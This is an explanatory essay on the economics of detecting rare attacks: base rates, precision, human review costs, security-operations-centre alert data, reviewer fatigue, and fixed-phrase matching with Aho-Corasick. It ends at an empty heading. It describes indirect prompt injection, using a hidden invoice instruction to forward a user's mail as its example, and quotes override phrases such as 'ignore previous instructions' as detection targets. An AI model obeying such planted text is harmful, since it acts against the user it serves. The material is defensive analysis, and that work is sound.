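# Choosing between fixed rules and learned detectors when attacks are rare and people must review every hit

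## Rare attacks, hit rates and why most alerts are false

Organisations that look for attacks in large streams of data, such as network traffic, login sessions or uploaded files, mostly use two kinds of automatic detector. A fixed rule is a written condition, such as a text pattern, that always gives the same answer on the same input. A learned detector is a model trained or prompted to score how likely an item is to be an attack, and it flags items that score above a threshold the defender chooses. With either kind, a person usually has to review each flagged item to judge whether it is an attack, which is slower and more expensive than running the detector. The choice between rules, a learned detector and some mix of them therefore depends largely on how many reviews people must do for each attack they find.

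A service might scan documents for indirect prompt injection before an AI assistant reads them. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes this attack as planting malicious instructions in the data or tools that a language model uses while completing a user's query. For example, an invoice might contain white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward the user's mail to a stranger. A fixed rule could search for "ignore previous instructions" and its many variants. A learned detector could be a small language model that reads and scores every document.

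Any item that a detector flags is a hit, whether or not it is an attack. Four proportions then describe the situation, and people confuse them all the time:

- The base rate is the share of all items examined that are attacks.
- The hit rate is the share of all items examined that a detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector flags.
- Precision is the share of hits that are attacks.

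The arithmetic also requires recall, the share of all attacks that a detector flags. The most serious mistake is to confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alerts that are false. If a vendor quotes a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the buyer can't work out the share of false alerts from that figure alone, because it also depends on how common attacks are.

An invented example shows how widely fixed rules and learned detectors can differ in the number of false alerts they produce. Suppose a service examines 10 million documents a month and each review costs it 5 dollars. Ten of the documents contain an attack, meaning text planted to make the AI system act against its user, whether or not the system would obey. The service runs a rule family, which is a set of related fixed rules aimed at one kind of attack. The rules produce 200 hits, of which 4 are attacks. The service also tries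 a learned detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and sends its hits to the same reviewers. The detector finds 8 attacks, including the 4 that the rules find, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,990 harmless documents.

| Invented example, one month | Rule family | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 200 | about 10,008 |
| Attacks among the hits | 4 | 8 |
| Recall | 40% | 80% |
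| Hit rate | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| False-positive rate | just under 0.002% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 2% | 0.08% |

The hit rate and the false-positive rate are nearly equal in both columns because almost every document is harmless. When attacks are this rare, a defender can count hits without reviewing them and use the hit rate as a close estimate of the false-positive rate.

Accuracy is useless here because a detector that never flags anything is right on 99.9999% of the documents, while the learned detector is right on 99.9%.

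### From base rate to precision

The link between these quantities takes two lines to derive. Out of N documents, the number of attacks is N × base rate, and the detector flags a fraction of them equal to its recall. The total number of hits is N × hit rate. Precision is the first count of flagged attacks divided by the count of hits, and N cancels:

precision = (base rate × recall) / hit rate

In the invented example, the rule family's precision is (0.000001 × 0.4) / 0.00002, or 2%. Since recall cannot exceed 100%, precision cannot exceed the base rate divided by the hit rate. If one document in a million is an attack, a detector that flags one in a thousand has a precision of at most 0.1%, whatever model it uses.

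The same formula also yields a requirement. The hit rate has two parts, the attacks flagged (base rate × recall) and the harmless items flagged ((1 − base rate) × false-positive rate). Putting that sum into the formula and solving for the false-positive rate gives the highest value that still allows a chosen precision:

highest false-positive rate = recall × [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]

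In the same invented example of 10 million documents, with recall at 80%, a defender who wants half of all hits to be attacks can accept at most 8 false hits a month, a false-positive rate of 0.8 in a million. The limit is 72 false hits for a precision of 10%, and 392 for the rule family's 2%. The learned detector produces 10,000, so to match the rules' precision it would have to flag about 25 times fewer harmless documents without missing any of the attacks it now catches. Raising recall from 80% to 100% would help little, because it would raise each limit by only a quarter.

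Dividing recall by the false-positive rate gives how many times more likely a detector is to flag an attack than a harmless document. This ratio is 800 for the learned detector, which is small against odds of a million to one that a document is harmless. For the rule family it is about 20,000, so although the rules miss 6 attacks out of 10, the share of attacks among their alerts is about 25 times higher. The rules are not necessarily the better choice, because the learned detector finds 4 attacks that they miss. Whether those 4 justify some 9,800 extra reviews depends on how much a review costs and how much damage an attack would have done.

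Precision also falls in tests of real prompt-injection detectors as attacks become rarer. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, the same fine-tuned language model has a precision of 0.893 when one text in ten is an injection and 0.070 when one in a thousand is. If its error rates held at one in a million, roughly one hit in 13,000 would be an attack. They might well not hold, because a false-positive rate is an average over whatever harmless items the testers used. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that precision depends on the mix of harmless items as much as on the rarity of attacks.

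### Axelsson's argument

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this arithmetic to intrusion detection systems, which search computer and network logs for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he argued that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit what these systems can do. He extended the argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. In Axelsson's medical example, a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, so a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

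For intrusions he started from four premises:

1. A small installation, with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, writes about 1,000,000 audit records a day. An audit record is a log entry for a single action.
2. Attackers attempt one or two intrusions a day. The calculation uses two.
3. An average intrusion leaves its mark on 10 records.
4. One security officer, who has other duties too, answers the alarms, and will stop believing in them if about half are false.

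Two intrusions of 10 records each make 20 records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector has perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. With a recall of 70%, which Axelsson thought more realistic, 58% are real. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer faces 100 false alarms a day, and precision is around 2% even if the detector misses nothing. Axelsson concluded that a useful system needs a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000. In 1999 he doubted that even systems built on explicit rules could achieve that while catching at least half of the intrusions.

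The percentages follow from the premises by Bayes' theorem, and that step is hard to dispute, but the premises vary in quality. The figure of 10 records per intrusion comes from an earlier study by Axelsson and colleagues of the traces that intrusions leave in one operating system's logs. The daily number of intrusions is a guess, and Axelsson calls his basic probabilities subjective. The limit on how many false alarms the officer will tolerate comes from research on people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships, because nobody had done the experiment in computer security.

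The argument depends on that last premise more than it seems to. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the officer sees about one false alarm a day, which anyone could look into. Axelsson worries that when too many alarms are false, people learn to ignore all of them, even if they have time to check every one. Confusingly, he uses "false alarm rate" both for the share of harmless events that raise an alarm and, a few paragraphs away, for the share of alarms that are false.

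### Records, events and attacks

A natural objection is that counting single audit records makes attacks look rarer than they are and exaggerates the problem of false alerts. Nobody reviews these records one by one, and because an intrusion leaves many traces, a defender can group related alarms.

Axelsson already bundles records, treating every 10 as one event. This gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. The base rate stays at 2 in 100,000 because bundling divides both the intrusive records and the total records by ten. Bundling raises the base rate only when each bundle holds more records than an attack produces, and Axelsson admits that he "somewhat skirted" the question of how large the bundles should be.

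The objection is right that the base rate depends on the unit being counted, but the false-positive rate depends on it too. Suppose the installation has 40 machines (an invented number), and treat everything that happens on one machine in one day as a single unit. If the two intrusions hit different machines, the base rate rises to 5%. But each unit now contains 2,500 events, any of which can set off a false alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 per event, and if false alarms are independent, about 35 of the 38 clean machines will raise at least one alarm every day. Precision rises from 2% to about 5%. The officer reviews 37 cases instead of 102 alarms, which is a real saving, but those cases cover nearly every machine. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per event, precision rises from about 67% to 68%.

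In practice, false alarms are far from independent. One badly configured server can raise the same alarm thousands of times, and bundling ought to do much better in such cases. But alarms from real attacks also cluster. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied alerts from the security operations centre (the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks) at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre's network monitor raised 14,429,534 alerts, of which 1,114, about one in 13,000, belonged to successful attacks. Those 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, and one compromised database server accounted for 1,101 of them.

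The alerts involved 1,869,671 different network addresses. Grouping them by address, and counting one address per attack, gives a precision of roughly one in 620,000. This grouping is crude, and a sensible defender would also split by time. Still, it leaves nearly eight times fewer items to review and makes precision almost fifty times worse, which suggests that counting single alerts overstated the detector's precision.

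Bundling can also discard information the reviewer needs. The centre's monitor already merged many scanning alerts from one source into a summary that left out the addresses of the scanned machines. Only 7.5 million of the 14.4 million alerts still identified a victim.

Searching documents for fixed phrases also produces mostly false hits. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then validated all the matches, partly by hand and partly by giving similar cases the same label. The share of hits that were real injections was 43% when counted by matching string, 48% by page and 29% by website.

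Those precisions are high for something so rare. The scan flagged one page in about 59,000 and confirmed one in 124,000. The confirmed pages give only a lower bound on the base rate, because the phrases cannot catch every wording. About 9 pages in a million were false hits, which is just within Axelsson's limit of 1 in 100,000. Fixed strings can therefore meet that limit, at least on this material, but their recall is unknown.

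The researchers counted every match in an HTTP header, the metadata a web server sends before a page, as a real injection without inspecting it, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 confirmed strings were counted this way. Without them, precision by string falls to about 30%, which most security teams would still consider good.

### What counts as an attack

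All of these percentages depend on which hits people choose to call attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres and concluded that the term "false positive" is too vague to be very useful. Their interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened, from what they called benign triggers.

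A false alarm in that sense is an error, in which a loosely written pattern matches something unrelated or a model misjudges an innocent file. A benign trigger is a correct match with a legitimate explanation. For instance, a rule for vulnerable versions of Java may find one on an old system that the organisation has decided to keep. At the Illinois centre, outside firms helping to test its defences set off 2.7 million benign triggers, and failures of its own logging system produced another 2.6 million.

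Other alerts come from failed attempts by real attackers. At the same centre, nearly all of the failed attempts that Yang and colleagues could identify were network scans, which look for ways into a system.

Scanning documents also produces alerts on text that only quotes an attack. In a post on prompt injections on the public web, Google (2026) reported that most hits from its naive searches of Common Crawl were harmless, and that many came from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Such a hit is a benign trigger for a rule that only looks for a phrase, but an error for a learned detector that is supposed to distinguish a planted instruction from a discussion of one.

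The Illinois data show how much hangs on where one draws the line. The alerts and the rules are the same in every row:

| What counts as an attack | Alerts that qualify | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks only | 1,114 | 0.008% |
| Successful and failed attacks | 3,949,759 | 27% |
| Anything the rule correctly describes, benign triggers included | 11,006,771 | 76% |

The other 24% of alerts were unexplained and could include attacks that the centre missed. The classification also relies on the centre's automatic blocking system to identify failed attempts, and an open research network, with legitimate users connecting from all over the world, differs from a typical company's network. These limitations could explain only a small part of the more than 3,000-fold difference between the first two rows.

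Axelsson guessed that there would be two attempted intrusions a day. The Illinois centre had about 6,800 alerts a day for blocked attempts, and 11 successful attacks in a little over four years. The centre is much bigger than his imaginary installation, but his figure still looks far too low for attempts, and it would be far too high if it counted only successful attacks.

Prompt injection has the same problem, and many people also plant instructions for AI systems without meaning any harm. Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl and two other sources, and confirmed 15,387 of their 31,206 matches (49%) as real instructions to a machine. About 4,100 of those tried to protect data, for example by telling a model not to train on the page, and about 3,100 tried to expose bots. Around 1,500 tried to manipulate reputations, for example by demanding a positive review. Only 13 tried to steal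 information. A defender who cares only about theft would therefore have a precision of 0.04% on the same matches, or one in 2,400.

Precision falls again if an injection must also succeed to count as an attack. When the researchers asked models to summarise pages containing the injections, closed-source models followed the planted instruction in 0.6% of trials and small open models in 4.2%. Multiplying the precision by these rates would not give a reliable figure, because the tests used distinct prompts, while a few popular ones appear thousands of times on the web.

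A defender has to decide what counts as an attack before calculating anything, and use the same definition for the base rate, recall and precision. An easy mistake is to combine recall from a test full of blatant attempts with a base rate from a record of successful break-ins, which gives a meaningless precision figure. A reasonable way to choose the definition is to consider what the reviewer will do with a hit. A service that strips every planted instruction out of a document, friendly or hostile, has reason to count them all. One that wakes an incident team at night probably wants to count only those that could do damage. In the invented example, the 10 attacks include attempts that would have failed. If only one of the rule family's 4 finds could have succeeded, its precision under the stricter definition is 0.5% instead of 2%, and the reviewers still have 200 documents to read.

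## What a human review costs, and when a hit is worth reviewing

Reading the rule family's 200 hits costs the service in the invented example 1,000 dollars a month. Whether that is worth paying depends on what the service gains when a reviewer confirms an attack. Usually the gain is a loss that no longer happens, because someone deletes the document or locks the account in time. A hit is worth reviewing when

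precision × loss averted > cost of a review

where the loss averted is the average saving per confirmed attack. Precision comes in because the reviewer opens a hit without knowing whether it is an attack. Dividing both sides by the loss averted gives the break-even precision, at which the value of the attacks found equals the cost of reviewing the hits:

break-even precision = cost of a review / loss averted

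Suppose confirming an attack averts a loss of 10,000 dollars, another invented figure. With reviews at 5 dollars, the break-even precision is 0.05%, or one attack in 2,000 hits. The rule family's precision of 2% is far above that, and the learned detector's 0.08% is also above it, even though 1,250 of every 1,251 of its hits are harmless.

The loss averted and the precision must use the same definition of an attack. Suppose only one of the rules' 4 finds could have succeeded, and stopping it saves 40,000 dollars. Counting all 4 as attacks gives a precision of 2% and an average loss averted of 10,000 dollars, while counting only that one gives 0.5% and 40,000 dollars. Either way, a hit is worth 200 dollars. Combining the 2% with the 40,000 dollars overstates the gain fourfold.

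Over a whole month, the value of a detector is

net value = attacks found × loss averted − hits × cost of a review − running cost

The running cost is what the service pays to operate the detector, not counting reviews. In the invented example, before subtracting this cost, the rules are worth 39,000 dollars a month and the learned detector is worth 29,960 dollars a month.

### Extra attacks and extra reviews

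The learned detector is the worse buy because, for 1,000 dollars, the rules already find half of the attacks it finds. A service that assessed each detector alone would miss this overlap and approve both, since each is worth more than it costs.

Reviewing the learned detector's hits costs about 50,040 dollars, or 6,255 dollars for each of the 8 attacks it catches. Replacing the rules with it adds 49,040 dollars in reviews and catches 4 more attacks, so each extra attack costs about 12,260 dollars. If catching an attack averts a loss of between 6,255 and 12,260 dollars, the learned detector saves more than its reviews cost, but the rules would still leave the service better off. Running both detectors together costs about the same, between 12,260 and 12,505 dollars for each extra attack, depending on how many harmless documents both of them flag.

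At a loss averted of 15,000 dollars the learned detector wins, by 69,960 dollars to 59,000. Other changes to the invented example can also flip the answer:

| Invented example, one change at a time | Extra reviews | Cost per extra attack | Better choice if each confirmed attack averts 10,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9,808 | 12,260 dollars | Rules |
| A review costs 1 dollar | 9,808 | 2,452 dollars | Learned detector |
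| A review costs 20 dollars | 9,808 | 49,040 dollars | Rules |
| Learned detector's false-positive rate is 0.01% | 808 | 1,010 dollars | Learned detector |
| Learned detector's false-positive rate is 1% | 99,808 | 124,760 dollars | Rules |
| Attacks are ten times as common | 9,844 | about 1,230 dollars | Learned detector |

A detector's running cost can matter as much as the cost of reviews, because the service pays it on every document, not just on hits. If the learned detector costs a hundredth of a cent per document, the total is 1,000 dollars a month, which adds 250 dollars to the cost of each extra attack caught. At one cent per document, the total is 100,000 dollars a month, twice the cost of the reviews.

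### What a review costs in practice

The 5 dollars in the example is probably low for a security team. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), by Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, models the economics of using language models in security operations centres. It uses American wage data for May 2025 to estimate that an analyst costs about 59, 78 or 101 dollars an hour, depending on seniority, with taxes and benefits included. At the lowest rate, 5 dollars pays for about five minutes of an analyst's time.

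In the model, a low-severity alert takes 10 minutes of work, a medium one 30 and a high one 60, and senior analysts handle more of the serious cases. At the analysts' wages, that comes to about $11, $34 and $83 per alert. The wages are well documented, but the times are estimates that Casoria and colleagues based on their own experience and had senior practitioners check, because there is no standard way to measure analyst effort.

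They assign only a fifth of the time to triage, the first check that separates real incidents from noise. A harmless hit that a reviewer can dismiss at that stage costs roughly 2, 7 or 17 dollars. These are the more useful figures when attacks are rare, because nearly all the hits a defender pays to review are harmless.

Two other sources from 2026 give shorter times for serious alerts. A user study in *SherAgent* (2026) found that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) timed analysts at a university's operations centre who used an AI assistant to gather evidence and draft reports. Over 108 tickets, the median time from loading a ticket to closing it was 11.5 minutes. The timings included hours when the analyst had gone home, so some tickets were recorded as taking days. The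 analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant. Nobody had timed the manual work, but one analyst guessed that it took 15 minutes for an ordinary ticket and up to an hour for an unfamiliar problem.

That spread matters because the decision rule uses the mean cost, and a median doesn't show the occasional review that takes an hour. Still, 10 to 20 minutes, or roughly 10 to 30 dollars, seems a fair estimate for an alert that someone has to investigate. Reading only one flagged passage in a document may well be quicker.

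Analysts spend much of their review time finding context. Banstola and colleagues watched analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and a small part of it making judgements. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the tool, and the networking team at the next desks didn't know about it either.

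### More hits than people can read

So far the service could buy as many reviews as it liked, but most teams have a fixed number of people. Suppose the invented service has one reviewer, who spends 150 hours a month on hits at five minutes each, which is enough for 1,800 reviews. The reviewer can read all 200 of the rules' hits and find 4 attacks. The learned detector produces 10,008 hits, and if the reviewer picks among them at random, the expected number of attacks found is 8 × 1,800 / 10,008, or about 1.4. Although the learned detector has twice the recall, the reviewer finds only about a third as many attacks with it, because most of the attacks it flags are never reviewed.

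When capacity is fixed, reading one hit means leaving another unread, so the reviewer should start with the hits that offer the largest expected saving per minute. In the example, the reviewer would read all the rules' hits first and then 1,600 others from the learned detector, which raises the expected total to about 4.6 attacks. Operations researchers have studied how to choose alerts under limited capacity, but the examples listed in the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) ran only in simulation.

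The Illinois supercomputing centre had this shortage on a large scale. Yang and colleagues counted 115,617,526 alerts there between April 2018 and July 2022, over the 1,329 days with data. The centre averaged 134,738 alerts a day up to August 2020 and 24,965 a day from December 2020. Heavy scanning by a botnet in early 2018 inflates the earlier figure, and the centre had improved its rules by the later period.

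In that later period, an automatic system handled 44.9% of alerts, mostly by blocking the address responsible. That left a team of nine with about 13,764 alerts a day to review. If all nine had worked eight hours every day on nothing else, they would have had 19 seconds for each alert.

Yang and colleagues classed 49% of the later period's alerts as benign triggers and at least 27% as failed attacks. They linked only about 0.01% to successful attacks.

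For each successful attack, the researchers also counted all the alerts raised that day. When someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, one of 24,921 alerts pointed to it. An attack through a previously unknown vulnerability produced 18 of 124,154 alerts.

More reviewers would not have caught every attack, because network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful ones. In those four, attackers took over accounts and then did things that barely showed on the network, such as stealing a few files or sending some phishing emails. The users noticed two of these attacks, and other people or tools caught the other two.

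Better ordering might have helped with the rest. In all three attacks of the later period, the affected machine had set off an unusually rare combination of alert types, so a team could review such combinations first. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only three cases and the researchers chose to present the measures that separated the attacks best.

In interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts describe the same shortage. The "99%" in the paper's title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the alarms are false positives but "we still have to look at them". The researchers concluded that most of these were benign triggers. Another interviewee said that a badly written rule that fires constantly is useless because nobody has time to review its hits. One customer sold a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop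 table" is also a database command that attackers use.

They had also surveyed 20 practitioners, of whom 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives and 12 agreed that the number of alerts is overwhelming. One respondent reported finding one real threat per 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 per 200. If each review costs 20 dollars, the first team breaks even when a confirmed threat averts a loss of 2,000 dollars, and the second when it averts a loss of 80 dollars. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers recruited through senior managers, so they are weak evidence about security teams in general.

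### Reviewers miss rare attacks

All these calculations depend on reviewers recognising every attack they open. Each reviewer acts as a second detector, with their own recall and false-positive rate. The share of attacks in the review queue is the first detector's precision, and when that share is tiny, reviewers may start to overlook attacks.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

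*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between rare targets (present in 1 to 30% of trials) and targets present about half the time. The results strongly suggest that people miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one, rather than because they become worse at telling targets apart from other things. When targets were rare, the evidence people demanded rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their ability to tell targets apart showed no reliable change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

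The true shift is probably smaller. The smallest studies reported the largest effects, a common sign of publication bias, and the researchers could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

The effect also appears in daily work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed these cancers much more often in normal screening than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this study for a miss rate of up to 30% among radiologists.

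It is unclear whether this carries over to security alerts. A security reviewer judges something a detector has already flagged, which is closer to classifying an object than to searching a picture for one, and the evidence on classification is mixed. In some classification experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people applied the label of a rare category more readily when they got no feedback on whether they were right, and less readily when they did.

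Reviewers probably drift towards dismissing hits, because customers complain about needless alarms, while a wrongly dismissed attack may never be discovered. But Alahmadi and colleagues also heard of analysts who monitor other companies' networks and pass on too many alarms for fear of missing something.

At the university centre, the AI assistant was unsure about 15 alerts for one kind of network tunnel. Analysts closed all 15 as harmless because students there often set up such tunnels. Banstola and colleagues reasonably treat this as knowledge the assistant lacked, but the same expectation would lead an analyst to close a sixteenth alert that was an attack.

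Adding the reviewer's errors changes the decision rule. A hit is now worth reviewing when

precision × reviewer's recall × loss averted > cost of a review + (1 − precision) × reviewer's false-positive rate × cost of a wrong confirmation

If reviewers in the invented example miss 30% of the attacks they open, switching to the learned detector catches 2.8 extra attacks instead of 4, at about 17,500 dollars each. That assumes reviewers are equally alert with both detectors, which seems optimistic because attacks make up 2% of the rules' hits but only 0.08% of the learned detector's. Many of the pooled experiments covered rates around 2%, but few experiments have gone below 1%. If reviewers missed half the attacks in the learned detector's queue and 30% in the rules' queue, they would confirm 4 attacks with the learned detector and 2.8 with the rules, and each extra one would cost about 40,900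 dollars.

More harmless hits also lead to more wrong confirmations. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 1% of harmless hits does so about 100 times a month with the learned detector and twice with the rules.

### What helps reviewers

Most laboratory attempts to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes in 2007, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together, and only one worked. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each, raised detection in the rest of the session, but they also raised false alarms. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help.

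Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a more practical version of the bursts in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. In one condition, they scattered another 50 trials among these, each with a T and followed by feedback. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airports already do something similar by adding fictitious weapons to images of real luggage, mainly for training and monitoring.

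In further experiments, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. The added trials seem to help mainly by making people expect a particular target, and less through feedback. A security team could add seeded tests (harmless imitations of attacks) to its review queue. If the results carry over, tests that all imitate last year's attack would do little to help reviewers catch a new one.

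This remedy also costs more with the learned detector than with the rules. With the added trials, a quarter of what Becker and colleagues showed the students contained a target. In the invented example, the service could reach that share by adding about 61 seeded tests to the rules' 200 hits, for about 300 dollars a month. It would have to add about 3,325 to the learned detector's queue, for more than 16,600 dollars a month. A smaller share might be enough, but Becker and colleagues did not test one.

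Having a second person review every hit doubles the cost of review, and experiments disagree on whether it reduces reviewers' tendency to miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted trials gave no better sensitivity than double screening. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards may help somewhat.

Breaks and shorter review sessions might also be worth trying. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people miss rare targets simply because they demand more evidence before reporting one.

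### Unknown losses and late reviews

A defender who doesn't know how much loss a confirmed attack averts can often still use the decision rule by working out how large that loss would have to be. In the invented example, if reviewers miss nothing, the fixed rules are worth their cost when confirming an attack averts more than 250 dollars in losses. Most services could tell whether it does without estimating the loss. Casoria and colleagues take the same approach to unnoticed mistakes by a language model. Their simulations leave out the cost of these mistakes, but they derive how many an organisation could absorb before the model stopped being worth its cost.

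The trick doesn't settle the choice between the rules and the learned detector, where the threshold is an average of 12,260 dollars averted per extra attack stopped and a few disasters may dominate that average. Suppose that stopping one attack in 1,000 averts a loss of 20 million dollars and stopping any other averts 100 dollars. The average is then about 20,100 dollars, so the learned detector is the better choice. If the disaster is one attack in 2,000, the average is about 10,100 dollars and the rules are better. The service can't learn from experience which rate is right, because at 4 extra attacks a month the learned detector would take about 21 years, on average, to stop a one-in-1,000 disaster that the rules miss.

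I don't think this makes the calculation pointless, but the choice then rests on a judgement about disasters, which the service should state openly.

 

Imagining a large enough disaster can also justify too much review. It could make reading all 10 million documents look sensible, even though that would cost 50 million dollars a month and find only 2 attacks that the learned detector misses, at about 25 million dollars each. Losses may also differ between attacks. An attacker who carefully words an instruction to avoid fixed phrases may be more dangerous than one who copies a well-known prompt. If so, catching the 4 extra attacks that the learned detector finds prevents more loss than catching the 4 that the rules find.

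Reviews also need to be timely, because they cannot prevent damage already done. In November 2021 an attacker entered a database server at the Illinois centre at 03:42, through an account with no password. The first alert came at 03:44, when the attacker was already downloading files to the server. The attacker then used the server to scan other networks and guess passwords until an analyst cut it off at 07:11, about three and a half hours after the alert. The review came too late to prevent the break-in, but it ended the attacks on others. Yang and colleagues found that more attacks began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. Faster review would therefore mean paying more people to work at night.

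In the decision rule, the loss averted should include only what a reviewer can still prevent at the time of review. If three quarters of the damage is done by then, the potential damage from an attack in the invented example must be 49,040 dollars, rather than 12,260, before the learned detector's extra reviews are worth their cost. A service can prevent damage before review by holding every flagged document until someone has read it, but this also delays harmless documents, about 10,000 a month with the learned detector and 196 with the rules.

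Defenders sometimes benefit from waiting before they act on a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives how long they should wait, given that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. In simulations, a simplified version of that policy did better than several common ones, such as acting after a fixed number of signals.

Even a very late review can prevent the next attack. Intruders at the Illinois centre used a compromised account to mine cryptocurrency, and the network alerts missed it. The team then wrote new rules for that behaviour, which later caught the internal account whose mining produced a single alert.

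## Fixed rules and tripwires

The Illinois team's new rules caught the second miner because it behaved enough like the first. Most fixed rules start this way. Someone studies an attack, picks a feature the next one will probably share, and writes it as a condition for a program to check.

### Matching one phrase, or thousands at once

The simplest fixed rule for documents is a search for one phrase, such as "ignore previous instructions". One phrase is never enough, because people vary their wording. Four verbs (ignore, disregard, forget, override), four ways of saying "previous" and four nouns make 64 phrases. A program that searched for each in turn would read every document 64 times.

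The Aho-Corasick algorithm, which Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published in 1975, finds all the phrases in a single reading. Before it reads any documents, the program arranges the phrases in a tree, where phrases with the same beginning share a branch. It then adds links that tell it where to continue when a partial match fails. Suppose the list contains three phrases:

- ignore all previous instructions
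- all previous rules
- previous instructions

The document contains the words "please ignore all previous rules". Real programs usually go letter by letter, but whole words are easier to follow:

| Word read | Partial match so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| please | none | |
| ignore | ignore | |
| all | ignore all | |
| previous | ignore all previous | |
| rules | all previous rules | match |

When the program reads "ignore all previous rules", its attempt to match "ignore all previous instructions" fails at "rules". It then follows a link from "ignore all previous" to "all previous", the longest ending of the words matched so far that also begins a phrase on the list. The word "rules" completes the listed phrase "all previous rules", so the program finds a match without going back to reread from "all", as a naive program would. If the last word had been "instructions", another link would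 have made the program report the shorter phrase "previous instructions" along with the longer one that contains it.

Search time depends on the length of the text and the number of matches, and hardly on the number of phrases. Corasick had written a slower program at Bell Labs for searching tapes by keyword. The new algorithm cut the cost of one bibliographer's search from over 600 dollars to 25.

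Khodayari and colleagues used the algorithm to search about 220 terabytes of web content for their 3,963 phrases. Collecting the pages took about four weeks on 50 parallel workers. Suppose the matching took the same workers another four weeks, which is probably a large overestimate, and each worker costs 10 cents an hour (both figures are invented). Matching 1.2 billion pages would then cost about 3,400 dollars, or 0.0003 cents a page. At that price, the service in the invented example would pay about 28 dollars a month to scan its 10 million documents, compared with 1,000 dollars to review the rules' 200 hits.

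The researchers also considered learned detectors but rejected them as too expensive for so many pages. At a hundredth of a cent per page, the bill would have been 120,000 dollars.

### Signature rules and tripwires

Signature rules and tripwires are both fixed rules, but they fail in different ways. A signature rule looks for features of known attacks, such as phrases on a list of suspicious ones. A tripwire flags an action that legitimate users should almost never take, such as opening a fake payroll file or logging in to an account that belongs to nobody.

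The false-positive rate of a signature rule depends on how often harmless material happens to look like an attack, as with the shop whose "drop table" furniture set off alarms. The defender has little control over that. With a tripwire, the defender can choose something that staff and customers have no reason to touch, such as a fake file. The defender also doesn't need to know how the attack will work, because an intruder who opens the file sets off the alarm however they got in.

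An article from USENIX, an association for computing researchers, describes decoys (cheap fake assets) and honeytokens (fake data) as defences that raise a high-confidence alert when an attacker uses them. The alert can still be a false alarm, because a backup program may open every file on a disk, including the fake ones, or a curious employee may open one. The defender can often predict these benign triggers and exclude the backup program in advance.

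Decoys are precise, but they miss any intruder who never touches one, so defenders plant many of them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants to deploy at least 5,000 decoy systems on the UK internet, 20,000 inside internal networks and 200,000 in cloud environments, along with two million honeytokens.

### Planted markers

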